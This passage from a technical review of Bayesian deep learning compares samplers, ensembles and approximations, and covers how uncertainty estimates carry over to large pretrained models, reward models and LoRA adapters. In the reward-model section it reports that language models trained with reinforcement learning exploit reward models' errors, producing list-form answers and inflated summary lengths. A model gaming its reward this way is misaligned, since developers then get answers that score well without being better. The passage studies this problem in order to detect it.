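The sampler is probably the most important difference. Holodnak and Wollaber's sampler changed only the 1,290 parameters of the output layer, so the features feeding that layer stayed fixed. The pSMILE chains moved all the weights, so different samples could use different features. Holodnak and Wollaber interpret their results as evidence that these simple techniques produce too little variety, not that exploring modes is useless.

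The saved weights also came from a much smaller budget of ten epochs at a small learning rate, while each pSMILE chain ran for the equivalent of about 150 epochs after training. Zhang and colleagues' cyclical sampler fits this explanation, because it sampled for only three epochs per cycle on CIFAR-100 and barely improved on a snapshot ensemble.

An improvement can also raise the log score noticeably while barely changing the Brier score. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 on 1% of the images, and sampling raises this to 0.05. The average log score rises by 0.039, about as much as in the ResNet experiment, but the Brier score improves by only 0.002. This can't fully explain the ResNet result, because accuracy also rose by 1.4 percentage points, which would normally show up in the Brier score.

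Comparisons at equal computation are harder to find. The clearest recent one is Sommer and Rügamer's airfoil experiment, in which a single chain matched a large ensemble that took longer to train. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, anchored HMC chains predicted slightly better than an equal number of trained networks and took about the same time, not counting the time to train the anchor. Both experiments used small networks.

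The CIFAR-10 comparison by Izmailov and colleagues is a rough check on a larger network. Their SGLD chain was more accurate than their 50-network ensemble, by 0.8 percentage points on ordinary images and 1.8 on corrupted ones, even though the chain took 10,000 epochs and the ensemble took 25,000 in total. This suggests that accuracy depends on more than the number of separate starts. However, the chain kept 900 networks, so each prediction took 18 times as much computation as with the ensemble. A smaller ensemble might also have done nearly as well with far less training, since accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 20 networks in the climate experiment by McAfee and Barnes.

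### Simple approximations in deep networks

A simple approximation to the mode's shape might provide any benefit of sampling within the mode with less computation. The simplest common choice is the mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own Gaussian and ignores correlations between weights. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues that this loses little in deep networks, because multiplying weights across layers creates correlations even when the weights are independent. For example, suppose two outputs equal $b_1 a$ and $b_2 a$, where $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent weights. The outputs share the factor $a$, so their covariance is $\mathbb{E}[b_1]\,\mathbb{E}[b_2]\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$, which is generally not zero.

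"Liberty or Depth" proves that, under mild conditions, a wide enough network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights can reproduce essentially any posterior distribution of predictions. But the proof doesn't show that training would find the right Gaussians. The paper therefore also tests networks of about 1,000 parameters, sampling their posteriors with the no-U-turn sampler and comparing Gaussian fits to the samples with and without correlations between weights. Ignoring correlations was harmful in shallow networks, but the harm shrank rapidly as the networks became deeper.

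The experiment deliberately used samples from a single mode, so it cannot show whether covering several improves predictions or uncertainty estimates. On ImageNet, Farquhar and colleagues compare published results for Gaussians with and without correlations and find similar accuracy. However, including correlations reduced the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.020 for a 161-layer network and from 0.057 to 0.028 for a 152-layer network. In the comparison with HMC, the mean-field method was also further from the reference than any other method that averaged several networks. Simple approximations may be good enough for accuracy, but there is weaker evidence that their uncertainty estimates are equally good.

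### Forcing networks to disagree

Wider coverage usually brings more disagreement, so it is tempting to aim for disagreement directly. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this by training 574 ensembles with an extra term in the loss that rewarded or penalized differences between the members' predictions. Their analysis splits the ensemble's loss into two parts:

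$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average loss of the members} - \text{diversity}.$$

Diversity among an ensemble's members improves its predictions only if the benefit outweighs any increase in the members' average loss. Rewarding diversity during training improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 70.2% with the strongest reward. Penalizing diversity was mostly harmless for ensembles of large networks.

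Large networks are usually confident and right, so disagreement between them is rarely useful. If two networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.01. Lowering one of those probabilities to 0.80 raises the networks' average loss to 0.117. The diversity term subtracts only 0.006, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.111. In regression, however, errors can cancel. If the correct answer is 10, for example, predictions of 9 and 11 average to it. Abe and colleagues found that large regression ensembles could benefit from the reward for diversity.

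The study is good evidence against treating disagreement as a goal in itself, but it doesn't test posterior coverage. A correct sampler includes networks in proportion to how well they fit the data and the prior, whether or not they disagree, whereas a reward for disagreement can favour it at the expense of fit. The study also leaves out methods that push networks apart in weight space.

### One larger network instead of several

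Abe, Buchanan and colleagues also question whether ensembles offer anything that a larger network can't. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. The two had almost the same Brier score, both on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

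They then tested whether disagreement offers an extra warning about unfamiliar images. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which splits exactly:

$$U(\text{ensemble}) = \text{average } U \text{ of the members} + \text{variance between members}.$$

For the photograph of the cat, the two networks predict 0.95 and 0.05. Each network has an uncertainty of 0.095 and the variance is 0.405, which add up to 0.5. If disagreement carries extra information, the variance should be higher on unfamiliar images even when the networks' uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images at equal levels of network uncertainty, using ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and found nearly the same variance for both.

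The ensembles were also about as accurate on shifted images as a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to be. Combining different architectures didn't change this. An ensemble still improves on its members, and Abe and colleagues recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance, since it isn't always easy to train a single network that does as well.

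These results are stronger evidence against using deep ensembles to approximate the posterior than against covering the posterior. In a model where exact Bayesian inference is possible, Abe and colleagues found that the variance did rise on unfamiliar inputs, even after they allowed for noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples. A better sampler might therefore show the rise in variance that their ensembles lacked.

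Some ensembles do provide it, including those McAfee and Barnes used to forecast El Niño. The kind of shift may explain the difference. Several of the image tests used new photographs of the same classes, while warming changed the physical patterns behind the forecasts.

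## Whether the methods carry over to large pretrained models

Almost all the networks discussed so far started from random weights, and most had fewer than 30 million weights. People who use large models usually start with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a huge collection of text or images. They then fine-tune it by training it briefly on a smaller dataset for their own task.

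Fine-tuning changes the sampling problem in two ways. All runs start from the same pretrained weights, so adding runs may not reach more modes. The model may also be so large that a sampler can update only a small fraction of its weights.

### Fine-tuning from a shared start

Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network share most of their starting weights, unlike the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. They differ mainly in the order of the training data and in any new layers for the task. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) compared ensembles of up to five such networks with ensembles whose members came from separately pretrained networks. The separately pretrained ensembles were clearly better on every task. The networks that shared a pretrained start also had no significant barrier on the straight line between them, unlike most networks trained from scratch, so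 they probably shared a mode.

Networks from a single mode can still make different predictions. The 30 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned from one network disagreed on a quarter of unusual photographs. But their predictions may vary too little for disagreement to be a reliable sign of error.

Reward models offer a good test. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

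$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so it would help to know which scores are doubtful.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied a pretrained language model several times and gave each copy a new random final layer. They fine-tuned all the weights of each copy on a different random half of a dataset of human comparisons of summaries. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but choosing the next summaries to label by how much the copies disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

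To find out why the ensemble failed to choose useful labels, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three copies and only 0.36 with 42. Even an ideal ensemble would fall short of 1, because it can predict only the typical size of an error and the actual error varies around that. Still, 0.36 is low, which is consistent with the failure. They suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause but did not test others.

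In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, the largest with 3 billion weights. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them was used to pick the best answer from a set of candidates, reward models with a different pretraining seed scored that answer much lower than those with the same pretraining seed did. The gap remained in larger models.

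They then built ensembles of five and used the average score to choose summaries. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed gave less than half the improvement. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data, so it might share the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a separate language model as judge, and the ensemble with five pretraining seeds again chose the best summaries. With this judge, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly at choosing dialogue answers. They were also similar on a third task, which rewarded factual consistency.

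This is the most direct evidence that a shared pretrained model limits an ensemble. But the pretraining seed also determined which text each model was trained on, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of different starting weights from that of different data.

Varying the pretraining seed did not fix errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with five pretraining seeds, about half of a dialogue model's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and because all the reward models favoured longer summaries, the problem could not be detected from their disagreement. Better coverage of the posterior would help with such errors only if some plausible networks avoid them.

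A large variance in raw reward scores is weak evidence that reward models disagree, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves its preferences unchanged. If one model scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them −5 and −6, the models agree completely about which is better and by how much, yet the sample variance of the first answer's score is 50. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that this freedom can inflate uncertainty estimates unless training restricts it. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) built ten reward models on one shared network and found a median variance above 3.81 in their scores for the same answer. That result is therefore weak evidence against the view that a shared start produces too little variety.

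### What frozen weights leave out

Many users cannot afford to fine-tune every weight, let alone sample them all. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

If $W_0$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$, where $r$ is the rank. The factor $\alpha$ scales the change. With $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

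Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, added such adapters to three matrices in the last layer of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, which left about 200,000 weights to train. They trained the adapters on 20 books, one after another. After each book, they fitted a Gaussian to the posterior and used it as the prior for the next. The model retained earlier books much better than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a Bayesian treatment of adapters can be useful, but a Gaussian around one solution does not describe other modes.

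Adapters have a smaller weight space but not necessarily a simpler posterior. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA,$$

so infinitely many settings of $A$ and $B$ give the same network. A Gaussian prior on $A$ and $B$ usually gives these settings different densities, as it does with rescaled ReLU units. Multiplying two weight matrices also creates the kind of degeneracy that Hitchcock and Hoogland studied in deep linear networks.

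Freezing weights also changes the distribution that the sampler targets. Let $u$ be the frozen weights, $v$ the weights that the sampler moves, and $f$ a prediction. The full posterior variance of the prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f \mid D) = \mathbb{E}_{u \mid D}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid u, D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{u \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid u, D]\big).$$

A sampler with $u$ frozen at $\hat u$ estimates $\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \hat u, D)$. This can approximate the first term if $\hat u$ is typical, but it omits the second term, which measures how much the average prediction would change with different frozen weights.

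Freezing some weights and sampling the rest can remove all of the posterior uncertainty about an output. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, with independent standard Gaussian priors. The training data show that $u + v = 0$, and the output for a new input is $u - v$. Many pairs of weights fit the data, and the new output has a posterior standard deviation of about 1.4. If $u$ is frozen at 0.3, then $v$ must be $-0.3$, so even a perfect sampler for $v$ would give an output of 0.6 with no uncertainty.

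The reward ensembles that use the fewest resources freeze almost all their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten scoring heads on one shared language model and trains only 20,480 weights, or 2,048 per head. If each head is linear and has a Gaussian prior, its posterior has a single mode, like that of the last-layer classifiers described earlier, so running more chains cannot find others.

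*RewardUQ* describes ensembles whose heads are small neural networks, with a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. The heads keep their different starting values in directions the data don't determine, so their predictions differ there. This variety is useful, but all the heads take the same features as input, and if those features don't encode what makes an answer bad, none of the heads will detect it.

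Sommer and Rügamer respond to doubts about how much computation sampling requires by recommending that users keep the pretrained weights fixed and sample only a selected part of the model. They point out that few users can train all the weights of a large pretrained model by ordinary means either. This answers the objection convincingly, but it doesn't recover the uncertainty that freezing the weights removes.

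### Ten chains on Llama 3

Duffield and colleagues tried partial sampling on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights. They froze everything except the last attention layer, which left 218 million weights to sample, or 2.7% of the model. They ran ten chains of stochastic-gradient HMC for 20 passes through a set of science textbooks and kept the final weights of each chain. They also fine-tuned the same layer once with SGD and took several samples from a single chain.

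For the test, they removed the last word from 100 scientific statements in English and asked each model to supply it. They then repeated the test with Samoan translations of the statements. The textbooks contained no Samoan. The detection score is the probability that a random Samoan statement receives higher uncertainty than a random English one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Detection, total uncertainty | Detection, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English |
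|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.62 | not available | 4.68 |
| One SGD run | 0.80 | not available | 4.20 |
| One chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Detection rose from 0.80 with one SGD run to 0.95 with ten chains. Two thirds of this gain came from using ten chains, and the rest from measuring epistemic instead of total uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is measured by the disagreement between networks, so measuring it requires more than one.

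The loss on English was worse, however, rising from 4.20 for the SGD run to 4.40 for the ensemble of ten chains. On geometric average, the ensemble gave the correct word about 18% less probability. The SGD loss had a standard deviation of 0.14 across seeds, so some of the difference could be chance. But an ensemble's loss is never above its members' average, so the ten networks must have averaged at least 4.40, which suggests that the individual chains were worse than the SGD run.

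Duffield and colleagues did not test ten plain SGD runs, which would have been the most useful comparison. They note that the noise that turns a deep ensemble into posterior chains becomes very small when the dataset is large. An ordinary ensemble might therefore have detected Samoan just as well, perhaps without the worse loss. The result supports averaging several fine-tuned networks, but it is weak evidence for sampling.

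The single chain's epistemic score of 0.17 is far below guessing, so its samples usually disagreed more about the English statements than the Samoan ones. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain was stuck in one mode and that its samples were too similar. The chain may also have been too short to move far, in which case the ten chains could have moved in different directions within the same mode. All ten were fine-tuning the same pretrained layer, so their disagreement doesn't show that they found separate modes.

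A shift to Samoan is also easy to detect, since a simple language detector could flag it. English questions about unfamiliar subjects would be a harder test and closer to what users need.

In this work, the Llama 3 chains sampled the layer's own weights, and the low-rank adapter experiment on Llama 2 used a Gaussian approximation instead of chains. Sommer and Rügamer nonetheless cite the work as a success in sampling low-rank adapters.

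Sommer and colleagues trained a language model with 10.8 million weights on Shakespeare, then used pSMILE to sample every weight. Sampling improved the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next piece of text, at every initial step size they tried over four orders of magnitude. Llama 3 has about 740 times as many weights, and the small model had no general pretraining, so this result provides little evidence about freezing or a shared start.

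### Repeating the pretraining

If a shared pretrained model limits variety, pretraining several could help. This is too expensive for the largest language models but feasible for prior-data fitted networks, which make predictions for tables of data. Such a network trains on a huge number of synthetic datasets, using some labelled rows from each to predict the label of another row. After pretraining, it takes the labelled rows of a real dataset as input and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights.

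The best possible predictions under this training are the exact Bayesian ones for the process that generated the synthetic datasets. A trained network only approximates them, and another pretraining run may give a different approximation. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether averaging over the network's own weights would improve its predictions.

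An ordinary posterior is awkward here because the supply of synthetic data is unlimited. As the number of datasets grows, the posterior shrinks towards the best-fitting weights. Hülskamp and colleagues instead sampled from

$$p_\beta(\theta) \propto e^{-\beta L(\theta)}\, p(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the average pretraining loss, $p(\theta)$ is a Gaussian prior and $\beta$ acts as an effective number of datasets. The spread within a mode therefore depends partly on the choice of $\beta$.

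They compared three kinds of averaging on 30 real classification datasets. The first was an ensemble of eight separately pretrained members, or four for the largest network. The second was a sampling method that started pSMILE chains from each member. The third fitted a Gaussian around one network and averaged 64 draws from it. The table gives the percentage improvement in log predictive density with up to 1,000 labelled rows, and then with up to 10,000, which exceeds the range used in pretraining.

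| Weights per network | Ensemble, compared with its average member | Sampling, compared with the ensemble | Gaussian, compared with its central network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10 / 2.65 | 0.27 / 0.35 | 2.48 / −0.24 |
| 2 million | 2.89 / 2.56 | 0.37 / 0.42 | 0.65 / −0.04 |
| 7.5 million | 2.67 / 2.82 | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.44 / −0.14 |
| 9 million | 1.69 / 1.81 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.18 / −0.06 |

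Separate pretraining helped at every size, by 1.7% to 3.1%, while sampling added at most 0.42%. The comparison is somewhat biased against sampling, because the ensemble had already removed part of the error before the chains began. The Gaussian column avoids this problem. With 1,000 rows, spreading out around one solution gave most of the ensemble's gain in the smallest network, but the benefit was much smaller in larger networks and disappeared with 10,000 rows.

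This differs from the results on images, where the same sampler clearly improved on a deep ensemble. The amount of data may be one reason. An image classifier trains on a fixed set of photographs that leaves many weights uncertain, whereas these networks train on a nearly endless stream of new datasets. Large language models train on enormous amounts of text, so they may be more like these networks than like image classifiers, but nobody has run the same comparison on one.

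Separately pretrained networks still disagreed when they were larger or trained on more data. Beyond about 10,000 synthetic datasets, the share of predictions on which two networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Enlarging the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million weights lowered it from 7.5% to 5.9%. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averaging helped mainly on a small number of inputs, probably ones that were rare in pretraining.

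Disagreement again reveals only the errors that members don't share. To measure the shared errors, Hülskamp and colleagues built a synthetic problem in which a small Bayesian neural network generated the labels, and used 24 long MCMC chains as a reference. The prior-data fitted network's average score was very close to the reference's. Yet with 4,096 labelled rows, its prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the inputs, so a good average score can hide many small but systematic errors.

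Finally, they pretrained eight full-size networks of 27.5 million weights, each for 27.5% of the usual training steps. The ensemble beat its average member on all 51 datasets in one benchmark. On the classification datasets, its overall rating was within the margin of error of the official network's. Training the members in parallel took about 37% of the official running time, but the eight runs together used about 2.2 times as many steps as the official run. This approach saves time only for someone with enough processors to train the members in parallel. It also requires control over pretraining, which most users of large models don't have.

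### Storing and using the samples

Even when sampling is computationally feasible, the samples can take up a lot of storage. Ten chains with 1,000 samples each give 10,000 sets of weights. At two bytes per weight, the 218 million weights from the Llama 3 experiment take 436 megabytes per sample, or about 4.4 terabytes for all 10,000. The table compares this with sampling the whole model and with sampling adapters like those on Llama 2.

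| What each sample contains | Weights | 10 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole 8-billion-weight model | 8 billion | 160 GB | 160 TB |
| The last layer of Llama 3 | 218 million | 4.4 GB | 4.4 TB |
| Rank-8 adapters on three matrices | 197,000 | 3.9 MB | 3.9 GB |

Sommer and Rügamer think storage is a minor obstacle. They recommend saving most samples, since disk space is cheap, and compressing them later. They argue that any organization able to train a model like GPT-5 could also afford the disks to store many copies of it. That is plausible, but prediction costs recur with every query, unlike the one-time expense of storage.

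Each prediction requires running every sampled network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that current Bayesian neural networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as one ordinary network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. That would be too much computation for a language model that answers millions of questions.

Partial sampling reduces the problem if the sampled weights are near the end of the network, because the earlier layers need to run only once for each input. If the sampled weights are all in the last layer of Llama 3, each extra sample repeats only that layer and the final step that turns its output into word probabilities, which together hold about 9% of the weights. If computation is proportional to the number of weights, ten samples take about 1.8 times as much as one, and 1,000 samples take about 90 times as much. Sampling adapters in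 the early layers saves much less computation, because everything after them has to run again for each sample.

Another remedy is distillation, which compresses a large set of samples into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. Sommer and Rügamer suggest several approaches, including choosing and reweighting the most informative samples, or training a second network to generate weights. They prefer these to thinning, which keeps only every tenth or hundredth sample regardless of what it contributes. Distillation can often remove many samples, since the first few per chain gave most of the benefit in several of the small regression experiments. Keeping ten samples per chain from Llama 3 instead of 1,000 would reduce storage from 4.4 terabytes to 44 gigabytes.

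It is hard to decide what the smaller set should preserve. Sommer and Rügamer note that estimating an average prediction takes fewer samples, and possibly different ones, than estimating the probability of a rare outcome. A set chosen to match the average on familiar inputs could leave out the few networks that disagree on unfamiliar ones. Compressing all the sampled networks into a single network is riskier. For the photograph of the cat, that network could learn to output the correct average of 0.5, but it could not show whether the sampled networks were all unsure or were confident in opposite answers. Sommer and Rügamer present distillation as a direction for research, so its effect on uncertainty estimates in large models is still unclear.

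### Many answers from one network

A language model can give many different answers to the same question with its weights fixed, so varied answers don't imply uncertainty over weights. Suppose two synonyms could fill a gap in a sentence. If every plausible network gives each word a probability of one half, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the epistemic part is zero. If half the networks give all the probability to one word and half give it all to the other, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. Repeated answers from a single network would be evenly mixed in the first case and identical in the second.

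Sommer and Rügamer accept that the value of epistemic uncertainty is unclear for open-ended writing, where many continuations are equally good. They see a stronger case for it when a language model has to choose from fixed options, as in sorting medical cases by urgency, where disagreement between plausible networks has a clear meaning.

Parallel tempering can also work on answers. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, keep the weights fixed and sample whole answers $x$ from

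$$\pi_\alpha(x) \propto p_0(x)^\alpha,$$

where $p_0(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer and $\alpha$ is at least 1. A higher power concentrates the distribution on the answers that the model considers most probable. This often improves reasoning, but it can also trap a chain in a plausible argument with an early mistake.

The method runs several chains with increasing powers $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_K$. To move, a chain picks a random position in its answer, keeps the text before it and generates the rest again, then applies a Metropolis-Hastings test. Neighbouring chains swap answers with probability

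$$\min\left(1, \exp\left[(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)\big(\log p_0(x_k) - \log p_0(x_{k+1})\big)\right]\right).$$

This is the usual swap rule with $-\log p_0$ as the energy and $1/\alpha$ as the temperature.

Tempering is much more practical over text than in weight space. Each chain stores a piece of text instead of another copy of the network. The model computes each answer's probability while generating it, so a swap needs no further run of the model and has no batch noise. Such noise in the energy is why tempering an image classifier's weights could require more than a thousand chains.

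Theodoropoulos and colleagues also corrected a flaw in earlier samplers, which regenerated text only up to the current end of the answer, so an answer could become shorter but never longer. In a small example with answers of at most two words, this flaw kept the samples 0.5 away from the target in total variation, while the corrected method's error shrank to zero. On tests of mathematics, science and coding, the full method beat ordinary sampling and models with extra reinforcement learning in nearly all settings.

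Sharpening a model's output distribution can improve its answers, but that doesn't make the remaining variety among them a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising these to the fourth power and renormalizing gives 0.84 and 0.16. The answers become more consistent although the model has seen no new data, and another plausible set of weights might still give the second answer a higher probability.
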